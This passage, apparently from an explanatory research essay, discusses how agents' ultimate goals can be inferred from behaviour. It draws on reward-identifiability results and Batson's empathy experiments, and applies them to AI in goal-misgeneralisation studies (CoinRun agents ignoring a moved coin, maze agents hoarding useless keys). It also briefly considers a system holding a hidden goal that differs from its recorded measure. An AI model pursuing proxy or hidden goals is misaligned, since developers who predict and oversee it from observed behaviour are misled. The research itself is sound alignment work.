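Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two environments is typically enough to identify its reward function up to a constant, as long as its actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Observing the agent under two discount factors can also be enough.

Suppose the website in the form-filling task starts to crash half the time after the model completes the form, and a crash ends the task. If the model's reward comes from sending the money, filling in the form is now worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, so the model should switch to the other job, which is worth 7. If it gets 9 for filling in the form whatever happens next, it should keep filling in the form. Its choice therefore distinguishes between the two reward functions. Experiments that break the link between a means and its end use the same idea.

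The result depends on Cao and colleagues' assumption that a reward can depend on the state and the action, but not on where the action leads. If it can also depend on the outcome, the shaped reward function gives 9 for a completed form that survives and 0 when the website crashes. Filling in the form is then worth 4.5 on average, as it is under the original rewards, so the model's choice no longer distinguishes the two reward functions. Changing the environment's dynamics would never distinguish them, because shaping preserves the best policy under any dynamics, provided that γ stays the same. However, the shaped function probably doesn't describe a different goal, because it rewards a completed form only when the model can still use it to send the money, and penalises the model for not doing so.

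Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the discount factors and how random the agent's choices are, which nobody knows for a language model. Observing the agent in more environments would not resolve the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann either, because if one combination of reward and planner fits a policy in every environment, reversing both gives another that also fits in every environment.

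A different reply is that many uses don't require the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer for that purpose. Someone who wants a second system to do the form-filling task well can therefore use either reward function, because both lead it to send the money. But the data aren't enough to determine whether the money or the form is the ultimate goal, because the two functions give different answers to that question.

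Skalse and colleagues also show how an ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become serious in another. Suppose that when a model presses a "donate" button, the money reaches the stranger half the time. The rest of the time the transfer fails, but the user thanks the model anyway. These three reward functions give pressing the button the same average value:

| Reward if the money arrives | Reward if the model only gets thanks | Average in the old environment | Value if the transfer always works |
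|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −990 | 5 | 1,000 |

In the old environment, it makes no difference which function an observer infers. Once the transfer always works, pressing the button could be worth almost anything, depending on which function was inferred. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of data, the inferred reward can be completely unconstrained wherever the effects of actions have changed. Partial identification therefore works well for someone who wants to reproduce behaviour in familiar conditions, but is much less reassuring for a developer who wants to predict behaviour in new ones.

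Skalse and colleagues show that choices between fragments of behaviour are more informative than choices between complete courses of action, so they can also reduce the ambiguity. Filling in the form, taken alone, has a reward of 0 under the original function and 9 under the shaped one. An agent that could compare fragments only by the reward within them would therefore reveal which function it had. But a language model's rating of a completed form would probably also reflect what the form makes possible, which would again mix the means with the end.

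The remaining reply is that some assumptions about rationality are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, noting that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. They argue that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. So they see their result as a reason to state such assumptions openly, not to give up on inferring preferences.

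Researchers can partly test this kind of assumption in an AI system by telling a model to win a game, then telling it to lose, and seeing whether it succeeds each time. If it does, it can evidently choose actions that serve a goal it has been given. The simplest explanation is that it uses the same ability for any goals of its own. A defender of the backwards planner could still object that the model plans differently when nobody has given it a goal, but this resembles the way an egoist invents a hidden benefit for every helpful act.

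### Bounds on behaviour in new settings

Even if an agent's past choices don't settle what it will do in a new setting, they may rule out some possibilities. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much can be ruled out. Their agent has a world model, which is a picture of what causes what, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the agent's situation, its decisions and the resulting utility. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The observer doesn't know what the agent believes would happen in other environments.

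Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments and aims for as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure, which is either high or low, also affects recovery. Suppose 40% of patients naturally have high blood pressure, and among them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system will now treat patients who all take another drug that makes their blood pressure high. Which treatment will it prefer?

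For the 40% who would have had high blood pressure anyway, the past data settle the matter. Treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 across the whole population. The other 60% have never had high blood pressure, so nobody has seen how the treatments would work for them in that condition. The system might believe that all of them would recover only with treatment 1, or that all of them would recover only with treatment 0. The overall advantage of treatment 1, in the system's view, therefore lies between these limits:

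0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues build two world models that match all the past data but lead to different treatment choices.

The observer could predict the system's choice if the old and new settings overlapped more. Suppose 80% of patients had high blood pressure naturally, and the treatments worked as before for them. The known part of treatment 1's advantage would be 0.4, and the unknown part would be at most 0.2 in either direction. The total advantage would then lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the system in several environments can tighten the bounds.

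The bounds widen when the observer knows less about the change. If the new patients are older, and the observer knows only that 90% of them have high blood pressure, the advantage of treatment 1 for those patients lies between about −0.55 and 1. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the range is −1 to 1, so past behaviour doesn't rule out any possible value.

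These limits all apply even though the observer knows the system's goal. Bellot and colleagues also briefly consider a hidden goal, which makes prediction harder. Suppose the system has developed its own idea of a healthy patient, which differs from the measure its developers record. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, they cannot predict the system's choice at all. But if the observer can assume that the system counts at least 90% of the recorded successes as successes too, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.64 and 0.82. This range is only a little wider than the original one, so past behaviour can still be informative when a hidden goal closely matches a visible one. However, the system's choices do not reveal the 90% figure, so the observer needs an independent reason to believe it.

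Bellot and colleagues reach a more negative result about whether a system intends to be fair. They call a decision fair if the system believes that the result would be just as good if the person had belonged to a different group. Someone who sees only the system's decisions cannot tell whether it believes this about any of them, because its past behaviour is compatible both with this belief and with a very different one.

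### A measurement with known answers

These theorems describe the limits of inference, but not how often it fails in practice. To measure that, researchers need agents whose goals they know in advance. Starace and Soule, in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, created some by telling Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, which character to play in a simple game. Each of the 36 characters combined one of four motivations (gathering wealth, staying safe, exploring or finishing quickly) with one of nine belief systems. The belief systems came from the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which a character is good, neutral or evil, and also lawful, neutral or chaotic.

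The characters moved around a grid and met people who tested their values, such as an officer offering power in return for help with a corrupt scheme. Starace and Soule trained neural networks to identify the assigned character from its actions. The networks also received text, including the characters' questions about their surroundings. The full collection contained 10,338 games with about 1.2 million behavioural sequences. Starace and Soule used most of it for training and tested the networks on games not used in training.

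| What the network had to recover | Options | Accuracy by chance | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned motivation | 4 | 25% | 98–100% |
| Assigned belief system | 9 | 11% | 34% |

Starace and Soule explain the difference by how many motives can produce each kind of behaviour. A character that wants wealth keeps picking up valuable things. A character that helps a traveller might do so out of duty, out of compassion, because a rule requires it, or to keep good and evil in balance. Harmful acts revealed more about a character, with networks correctly identifying evil characters 43% of the time on average, compared with 30.5% for good ones. The best result, 59.4%, was for characters who were both chaotic and evil.

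The 34% figure is not a limit on what behaviour can reveal. An older type of network reached only 24%, so a better one might exceed 34%. The figure could also be low partly because the model played its characters poorly. In one game, a chaotic evil character received an offer to help a warden abuse prisoners but reported the abuse to the authorities. The scoring system still gave this action 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the character. Starace and Soule suggest that the model's safety training produced such behaviour. If that training made characters with different assigned beliefs act alike, the networks would have had little to distinguish them by, but this wouldn't show that the beliefs themselves lead to the same behaviour.

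The near-perfect result for motivations shows that the networks could identify the aim the prompt had assigned, not that the aim was ultimate. Wealth, like money in a fitted ranking, may be only a means. A character would pick up the same gold coins whether it wanted to become powerful, feel safe or give them away. The model playing the character gathered wealth because a prompt told it to, and it might have been following an instruction, seeking approval or predicting what such a character would do next. The networks had no labels for any of these possibilities, so even perfect accuracy would not help to distinguish them.

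The task was also easier than judging an AI system in ordinary use. The networks had to pick from a fixed list of goals that always included the right answer. Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character scored at least 0.7 for acting as assigned, which excluded the most confusing games. Real systems may have several goals at once, pursue them inconsistently, or have none of the goals on an observer's list.

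A single small model also played all the characters, and the networks learned its particular way of playing them. When Starace and Soule tested the same networks on characters played by three other models, accuracy fell to 59–64% for motivations and 11–22% for belief systems. The networks still reliably recognised characters who sought wealth, but often missed those who wanted to stay safe. When Llama 3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family, played the characters, the networks assigned 99% of the games to a single belief system, lawful good. A separate judge found that this model played its characters as faithfully as the other models did, so poor acting does not explain the failure.

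## Designing experiments that separate ultimate from instrumental goals

When one act serves two goals, an observer can learn which is ultimate by watching what the agent does once it can reach one without the other. Batson and Shaw give the example of Suzie, who loves music, and her colleague Frank, who has plenty of money. One morning Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank, and he wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. At lunchtime her father gives her two tickets to the concert. If she then walks past Frank and invites John, Frank can be fairly sure that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

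The tickets separated the two explanations because they gave Suzie a way to get to the concert without Frank. Batson built his experiments on the same idea. According to In-Mind's article on them, if people still do something when it is no longer the best route to a goal, that goal is not ultimate. Asking people why they helped won't work, because they often don't know or won't say.

To apply the rule to helping, an experimenter picks a selfish goal that might explain the help and offers an easier way to reach it that does nothing for the person in need. People who want only the selfish goal should take the easier way, while people who want the other person to be better off should still help. The pattern of acts across conditions can therefore reveal a motive that no single act reveals.

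Batson applied this method to empathy, meaning feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need. He distinguished it from personal distress, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself. Earlier studies had found that people who feel empathy are more likely to help. Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* holds that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. But empathy might also lead people to help because it is unpleasant to feel, makes them expect blame if they do nothing, or makes them look forward to praise.

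### Elaine's electric shocks

The most popular selfish explanation of helping was that people feel bad when they see someone suffer and help in order to stop feeling bad. Batson and four colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 1981 and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The participants were 44 women students, 11 in each of four conditions.

Each student watched a scripted recording that she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine, played by an actor, appeared to find the shocks very uncomfortable. After her second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them. The assistant suggested that the student watching might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would.

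To vary how much empathy the student felt, the researchers gave her a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Elaine's answers closely matched the ones the student had given some weeks earlier in the high-empathy condition, and were very different in the low-empathy condition. To vary how easy it was to escape, the researchers told some students that they could go if they declined, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials if they did.

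Students who leave no longer have to watch Elaine suffer, but her suffering continues. If empathic students help only to end their own discomfort, easy escape should reduce their helping, as it should for students who feel little empathy. If they want Elaine's suffering to end, they should help whether or not escape is easy. The empathy-altruism hypothesis therefore predicts little help only in the cell of the table where empathy is low and escape is easy, and a lot of help in the other three.

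| | Low empathy (Elaine is different) | High empathy (Elaine is similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 2 of 11 helped (18%) | 10 of 11 helped (91%) |
| Difficult escape | 7 of 11 helped (64%) | 9 of 11 helped (82%) |

The results fit that prediction well. The low-empathy column is essential to the argument, even though the hypothesis is about people with high empathy. Without it, a sceptic could say that the empathic students hadn't noticed they were free to go, or that eight more trials weren't unpleasant enough to matter. The students with low empathy evidently noticed, since most of them left when they could and most of them helped when they couldn't.

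Their behaviour also shows that making a sacrifice to help someone does not by itself prove that the help is selfless. Seven students agreed to take shocks for someone they felt little empathy for. Few such students helped when escape was easy, so most of the seven probably preferred the shocks to watching eight more trials. Batson and Shaw make a similar point about heroes and martyrs, who may be admired more the more they sacrifice. They therefore leave self-sacrifice out of the definition of altruism.

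Each group had only 11 students, but chance would produce a difference as large as that between 2 and 10 helpers only about once in 500 experiments, so the effect of empathy under easy escape is convincing. The evidence in the control column is much weaker, because a difference as large as that between 2 and 7 helpers would arise by chance about once in 12 experiments. Similarity might also have done more than raise empathy, for example by making students fonder of Elaine or making them feel more obliged to her.

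Later experiments address some of these doubts. In many of them, Batson and his collaborators induced empathy in some participants by asking them to imagine how the person in need felt, and asked others to stay objective. They also varied the ease of escape in a second way and used a different situation of need. According to the encyclopedia, five of the six experiments on this explanation showed the same pattern.

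### How costly the help should be

Most students in three of the four cells agreed to help, which creates a ceiling problem. A yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish barely willing students from eager ones, so a difference in motivation may not appear in the helping rates.

Suppose a student helps Elaine whenever her motives for helping are together stronger than her aversion to the shocks. Her desire to relieve Elaine has a strength of 6, and her desire to avoid watching eight more trials has a strength of 3. The second desire gives her a reason to help only when escape is difficult, so her motives total 6 under easy escape and 9 under difficult escape. If her aversion to the shocks is 5, she helps in both conditions, and her behaviour doesn't reveal the selfish motive. If her aversion is 8, she helps only when escape is difficult, which reveals it.

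But the higher cost also hides her altruism. A second student who cares nothing for Elaine, but values avoiding the eight trials at 9, behaves the same way at a cost of 8. At a cost of 5, the two differ because the second leaves as soon as she can. An experimenter has to choose a cost high enough that purely selfish people prefer to leave, but low enough that concern for Elaine can outweigh it.

In the one exception among the six experiments, in 1983, Batson and his collaborators told participants that the shocks they would take were the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a lot of empathy helped less when escape was easy. Batson's reading is that their altruistic motive was real but weaker than their wish to avoid pain. That is plausible, and the researchers had expected the result, but the same result would follow if there had been no altruistic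 motive. So when a selfish goal can be met more easily without helping, continued helping is much stronger evidence against that goal as the whole explanation than stopping is against altruism.

### Avoiding blame and guilt

Someone who leaves the room no longer sees the suffering, but other people may still think badly of them for leaving. To test whether empathic people help in order to avoid blame, Jim Fultz, Batson and others (1986) had students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. The students could then volunteer to spend time with her.

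In one condition, the experimenter would read the notes too, and Janet would learn of any refusal. In the other, the notes came in a sealed envelope, the student's reactions were anonymous, and her answer went to a professor who apparently knew nothing about Janet's loneliness. If the student declined, Janet would never know that anyone had asked. Students with high empathy offered more time than students with low empathy even when a refusal would stay secret, so fear of blame was a poor explanation. The wish to escape the sight of Janet's need was also a poor explanation, because students who declined would presumably hear no more from her.

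Guilt is harder to remove, because people can still feel it after they leave. Batson and Shaw describe three experiments from 1988 that gave people an excuse not to help. In one, a pledge form showed that either five of seven previous people had agreed to help a young woman, or only two had. Another let participants work either for raffle tickets or to reduce a peer's shocks, and told some of them that most people preferred the kind of task that happened to earn tickets. In both, the excuse did not reduce helping among people with high empathy.

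In the third design, participants could offer to take a peer's shocks, but had to pass a qualifying test first. The researchers told some of them that most students pass and others that most fail. Someone who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer, do badly on a test they were told is difficult, and blame the difficulty. Participants with low empathy scored worse when they thought the test was difficult. Those with high empathy scored better, which makes sense if they wanted to take the shocks and thought they would have to try harder.

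This result is stronger evidence than the offers alone, because it measures how hard people tried to help when volunteering would have been enough to look good. Still, all three experiments rely on the assumption that an excuse reduces the guilt people expect to feel. Batson and Shaw admit that nothing could do this for someone whose guilt is automatic, and argue only that few people are like that. A defender of the guilt explanation could reply that empathy itself makes excuses unconvincing.

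### Gaining rewards and sharing joy

Another of the 1988 experiments used the fact that only the person who helps gets the praise and the better opinion of oneself that helping brings. Participants expected an easy, risk-free chance to save someone from shocks, and half then learned that they wouldn't get to help. In each half, some also learned that the threat of shocks had gone away by chance.

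If empathic people want credit for helping, they should feel worse when they lose the chance to help, even if the danger has passed. But their mood improved whenever the other person was safe, regardless of who or what was responsible. It improved less when the other person still faced shocks and the empathic people could not help.

*Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) discusses desires that involve both oneself and someone else, such as the desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering. The encyclopedia reports that some philosophers find these hard to classify as selfish or altruistic. Someone who wants to be the one who relieves the friend's suffering should be disappointed when a stranger does it first. The empathic participants apparently were not disappointed, though the experiment measured their mood and not what they would have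 done.

The researchers also tried to find out what people were thinking about while deciding whether to help. They used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and respond more slowly if they are already thinking about something related to it. Participants had heard about a young woman who was struggling to keep her younger brother and sister from being put up for adoption after their parents died. Among those with high empathy, helping was associated with slower responses to words about her situation, such as "adopt" and "tragic", but not with slower responses to reward words such as "praise" or punishment words such as "guilt". Thoughts of reward might still influence people without slowing their responses, so the finding supports the altruistic explanation but does not rule out the selfish one.

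A subtler proposal is that empathic people help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. The mood experiment does not count against this, since they could share that relief no matter who brought it about. Kyle Smith and colleagues (1989) tested the idea by telling only some participants that they would hear how their help had turned out. Empathy went with more helping in both groups, which fits altruism. But a check suggested that the attempt to vary empathy had failed, so the researchers regrouped participants by how much more empathy than distress they had reported. In that analysis, empathy made no difference to helping when participants expected no news. Batson and Shaw doubt that the regrouping was valid, but they also have little confidence that the experiment supports altruism.

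*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* reports three further experiments. One again varied whether helpers would receive news. In the other two, nobody could help, but participants were told that the person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, and then chose whether to hear from that person again. People who want to share in joy should be keenest to hear when good news is most likely. Participants with high empathy chose to hear more often than those with low empathy, but their interest did not rise steadily with the chance of good news. This counts against the idea that they were looking for joy, but not against every selfish explanation, because someone worried about another person may find it uncomfortable not to know, and any news would end that discomfort.

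### Relieving sadness

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. On this account, anything else that improved their mood would serve the same purpose. In experiments published in 1987, the researchers found that people with high empathy helped less if they had reason to think that nothing could change their mood for the time being.

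The disagreement that followed was largely about method. Batson and Shaw say that the 1987 experiments accidentally distracted some participants, and that they may have helped less as a result. They prefer a design that promises some people an enjoyable experience whether or not they help. If empathic people help only to feel better, the promise should make them less likely to help.

Mark Schaller and Cialdini used this design in 1988 and claimed weak support for the sadness explanation. The amount of help people offered differed in the direction they predicted, but the difference was reliable only in an analysis that accounted for the time of the semester, which they chose after seeing the data. The proportion of people who helped fitted altruism at least as well as the sadness explanation. Batson and his collaborators ran two similar experiments in 1989, one with shocks and one with the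 bereaved young woman. In both, empathic people kept helping despite the promised pleasure. An independent group led by David Schroeder had also found no support for the sadness explanation. Batson and Shaw conclude that the explanation is probably wrong, but add that "of course we may be the ones who are wrong".

### Escaping the thought

The Elaine experiment rests on the assumption that leaving the room ends the discomfort, but this may be true only of people with low empathy. The encyclopedia's discussion, which draws on a 2010 chapter by the philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder, gives the example of people who leave their own mother in grave distress, who would probably not expect to stop thinking about her. If empathic students expected to stay distressed about Elaine after going home, helping would be their best way to feel better in both conditions, and the selfish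 and altruistic explanations would predict the same results.

The objection is that students with high empathy did not see leaving as a way out. This is serious because the experiment is informative only if they did, and the control column shows this only for students with low empathy.

*Altruism or psychological escape* (Stocks, Lishner and Decker, 2009) tested the objection that people who feel empathy help so that they can stop thinking about the person in need. It varied how easily participants expected to escape the thought of that person, as well as the sight. Empathy still went with helping when participants believed they could fairly easily escape the thought. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a chapter on these experiments, reports that both studies favoured altruism. It adds that, according to some other research, physical escape had also provided psychological escape in the earlier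 experiments. The objection was reasonable, but the direct evidence is now against it, at least for strangers in a laboratory. Nobody has shown the same when the person in need is the participant's mother.

### Merging self and other

In 1997 Cialdini and four colleagues raised a different problem by proposing that people who feel empathy come to see part of themselves in the other person. If so, helping that person would be a way of helping oneself, and Batson agrees that the contrast between altruism and egoism would then lose its meaning.

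To measure this "oneness", Cialdini's group showed participants seven pairs of circles, each pair overlapping more than the last, and asked which pair best represented their relationship with the person they might help. They also asked to what extent participants would use the word "we" to describe themselves and that person. From three studies, they concluded that oneness led to helping and that empathy did not.

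According to the encyclopedia, these questions measure the wrong thing. If Sophia saves money at 30 for when she is 70, she is looking after her own interests, because she will still be the same person. But two people who have similar tastes, draw overlapping circles and call themselves "we" are still two people. May observes elsewhere that anyone who really believed she existed in two bodies at once would be delusional. The circles therefore give no reason to think that helpers confuse themselves with the people they help.

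That leaves the narrower claim that oneness, whatever it is, explains the helping usually attributed to empathy. Batson and his collaborators criticised the methods behind this claim and ran two experiments in which empathy clearly contributed to helping. A much larger study by William McAuliffe and colleagues in 2018, with 680 online participants and a preregistered analysis plan, also found that empathy increased helping. This is reassuring because most of the earlier experiments were small, but it doesn't show which goal explains the link between empathy and helping.

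### Being fair and looking fair

Batson used the same logic to study commitment to a moral principle. Someone who divides things fairly may care about fairness or only about seeming fair. Offering people an easier way to seem fair without being fair would separate the two motives.

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) describes one such experiment. Each participant assigned one task to herself and another to a second person, whom she would never meet and who would think chance had decided. One task offered raffle tickets for a prize, and the other was dull and offered nothing. In one version, the researchers told participants that most people thought a coin flip was the fairest way to decide, and gave them a coin they could flip in private.

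Of 20 participants, 10 flipped the coin and 10 did not. Nine people in each group gave themselves the better task. With a fair coin, nine or more of the ten flippers would win only about 1% of the time, so some almost certainly ignored or reinterpreted the result. About five would have lost an honest flip, yet only one gave the other person the better task. Roughly four people therefore probably lost the flip and took the better task anyway, but we can't tell which four, because several of the nine may have won fairly.

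Batson called this moral hypocrisy, which he defined as wanting to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. Wanting to feel or look fair would explain why someone flipped the coin and then disregarded the result, while wanting a fair outcome would not. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson, Thompson and colleagues labelled the two sides of the coin so that nobody could be vague about what heads meant, but the bias persisted. It disappeared when participants read that fairness was important and then decided in front of a mirror. In that condition, those who flipped the coin gave the other person the better task about half the time.

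The mirror result is easy to overinterpret. A mirror makes it harder for people to overlook the gap between their standards and their behaviour, and so harder to seem fair to themselves without being fair. If being fair became the only way to seem fair, people who wanted only to seem fair to themselves would behave just like people who valued fairness for its own sake.

Weak commitment, rather than hypocrisy, could also explain the biased flips. Some participants may have meant to follow the coin, lost, and found the raffle tickets too tempting. Their commitment would have been real but weak, like that of the empathic participants who were unwilling to take clearly painful shocks. The experiment is good evidence that many people who used a fair procedure were not committed enough to accept an unwelcome result, but weaker evidence about what they wanted when they picked up the coin.

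### An endless supply of selfish motives

Sober and Wilson's objection applies to the whole series of experiments, because each one removes a single psychological benefit and a defender of egoism can always suggest another. The psychologists Michael and Lise Wallach (1991) stated a similar view in the title of their reply to Batson and Shaw, *Why Altruism, Even Though It Exists, Cannot Be Demonstrated by Social Psychological Experiments*. They denied that this method could refute egoism, but they did not defend egoism itself.

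A person may also have two selfish motives, each strong enough on its own to make her help. Suppose a student values ending her own distress at 4, avoiding guilt at 4, and avoiding the burden of helping at 3. If she can escape the distress by leaving, she still helps to avoid guilt. If she has an excuse that removes the guilt, she still helps to end her distress. Two experiments that each removed one motive would therefore seem to rule out both, although she has no others. Only an experiment that removed both at once would reveal that she is selfish.

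Batson answers that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, can account for all the results. With Shaw, he argues by elimination, and he tentatively accepts altruism until someone offers a plausible new alternative. This is a reasonable reply to an egoist who merely says that there must be some hidden benefit. It is less convincing against combinations of egoistic explanations, because most of the experiments made only one selfish goal easier to reach. The most helpful results for Batson's case point directly to the other person's welfare as the goal, such as the extra effort on the difficult qualifying test and the improved mood when someone else's danger passed by chance.

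Batson and Shaw also reply to the argument that egoism is simpler. They say it made sense to prefer one kind of motive to two as long as selfish motives could explain every case. Once there is good evidence of altruism in some cases, simplicity no longer favours a selfish reading of the ambiguous ones.

The encyclopedia offers a new alternative explanation of the kind Batson asked for. Many people believe that God sees everything and punishes those who fail to help. They would expect God to know what is in a sealed envelope and to notice someone deliberately failing a test. If they also think that this punishment is more likely when they feel empathy, fear of it could explain both the Janet and Elaine experiments. Comparing religious with non-religious participants could test this. The mood experiment already fits the explanation badly, because people who lost the chance to help through no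 fault of their own had nothing to fear, yet they felt better if the other person was safe.

### Wanting to follow a norm

Even completely refuting egoism would not establish altruism. Batson recognised that people might help in order to uphold a moral principle, one of the four ultimate goals he distinguished, and wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence for or against principles working as ultimate goals. The encyclopedia calls his conclusion premature for this reason, and argues that the gap between refuting egoism and establishing altruism is larger than he thought. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich have proposed that people have ultimate desires to comply with the norms of their culture. These norms include rules about almost any activity, and nobody would call most of them moral principles.

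Suppose a student has absorbed the norm that people should help those whose suffering moves them, and wants to follow it for its own sake. Leaving the room would not satisfy that desire, nor would secrecy, an excuse or a promised treat. She would help Elaine in both escape conditions and Janet in both secrecy conditions, as an altruist would. But her ultimate goal is to follow the norm, not to promote her own welfare or Elaine's. The experiments were designed to separate altruism from egoism, and we can't expect them to separate altruism from a goal their designers had not considered.

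Some of the results bear on this possibility. Empathic participants helped even after learning that most people had refused, which suggests they weren't trying to do what others do, though they could still have been following a rule about what people *ought* to do. In-Mind also mentions evidence that empathy can make people unfairly partial to the person they feel for. That counts against fairness as their ultimate goal, though they might be following a norm of loyalty. To test properly whether people are following a norm, an experiment would need a situation where helping the person breaks that norm, or where someone can satisfy the norm without making the person better off.

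Some help may not come from any ultimate desire. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett (2015) distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habits, which repeat whatever was rewarded in the past, and from "Pavlovian" responses, which natural selection has built in. A habit of helping can continue where it no longer brings a reward, and so pass a test designed to detect reward-seeking. Toddlers of 18 months will leave a new toy and cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even when nobody rewards them. They are probably too young to be managing their reputations, but adults may have rewarded them for similar acts before.

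The encyclopedia concludes that Batson and his collaborators have made a strong case against many forms of egoism, and have arguably made more progress in four decades than philosophers made in two thousand years by argument and anecdote. It does not accept that they have shown altruism exists, because norms, principles and habits remain possible explanations. That seems right if all the rival explanations are considered together, but the experiments do let us be fairly confident that empathic people don't help only to stop feeling bad.

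### The method in steps

Batson and Shaw describe two steps, which are to list the possible goals and then to observe behaviour as the relationship between those goals changes. The experiments and the objections to them make it possible to be more specific:

1. List every goal the act could serve, including goals that are neither selfish nor altruistic, and include habits that have no goal. An experiment can't rule out an explanation that makes the same predictions as the favoured one.
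2. Choose one suspected goal and create a cheaper route to it that does nothing for the person in need.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts in every condition. If two explanations predict the same pattern, change the design.
4. Set the cost of helping high enough that people who want only the suspected goal will take the cheaper route, and low enough that concern for the other person could outweigh it.
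5. Include a group that should take the cheaper route, to show that it works.
6. Check that the people of interest also believe that it works. The control group's beliefs may differ from theirs, as they might have in the Elaine experiment.
7. Compare the whole pattern with the predictions. If people keep helping, the suspected goal is not the full explanation. If they stop, other goals may still be present but too weak to outweigh the cost.
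8. Repeat the test for the other goals on the list, and open the cheaper routes to several of them at once, in case any one of those goals would be enough to produce the act.

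## Running such experiments on AI systems

AI systems are in some ways easier to test than people. An experimenter can run the same system thousands of times, and sometimes knows exactly which reward its developers used in training. The clearest results come from small game-playing programs, where one change to the game can distinguish between two possible goals.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. The trained agents were good at reaching the coin, but this was equally consistent with the goal of getting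 the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They were evidently not pursuing the coin, although it was the only thing that had ever earned them a reward. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The skills matter because an agent that wandered about or fell into the lava would have revealed very little about its goals.

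An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small lead may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

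"Reach the end of the level" could mean moving right or getting to the wall. To separate these, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The network that chose the actions had been trained alongside a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent as a whole may not have had a single goal.

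The agents may have valued being on the right for its own sake, or they may have learned a rule of moving right whenever they could. Moving the coin provides strong evidence that reaching it was not their goal, but several other explanations remain possible.

A little variety in training was enough to change the result. In the original training, the two goals led to the same behaviour, just as helping and seeking approval do in requests where help and approval always coincide. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much better at going for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

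### Collecting keys that open nothing

In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward, so keys are useful only as a means of opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

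The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. If it had wanted keys only as a means of opening chests, it should have stopped once it had enough.

An agent that wanted only to open chests might also collect too many keys if it couldn't work out how many it needed. Someone who buys too many eggs for a cake doesn't necessarily value eggs for their own sake. But the game displays the keys the agent already holds in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach those, leaving chests unopened. This is harder to explain as a miscount. It suggests that the agent was responding to the sight of keys, which could be a learned rule as easily as an ultimate goal.

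### A formula for unequal shares

Language models have no test as simple as moving the coin, because they have had many kinds of training and a prompt can change how they interpret the task. Economists' experiments on sharing are a natural place to start, because they have a formula for converting offers into a measure of concern about inequality.

Cook and colleagues fitted such a formula to the dictator-game offers of the downloadable models they tested. If p is the share of the pot that the model offers, the value of the offer to the model is:

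v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

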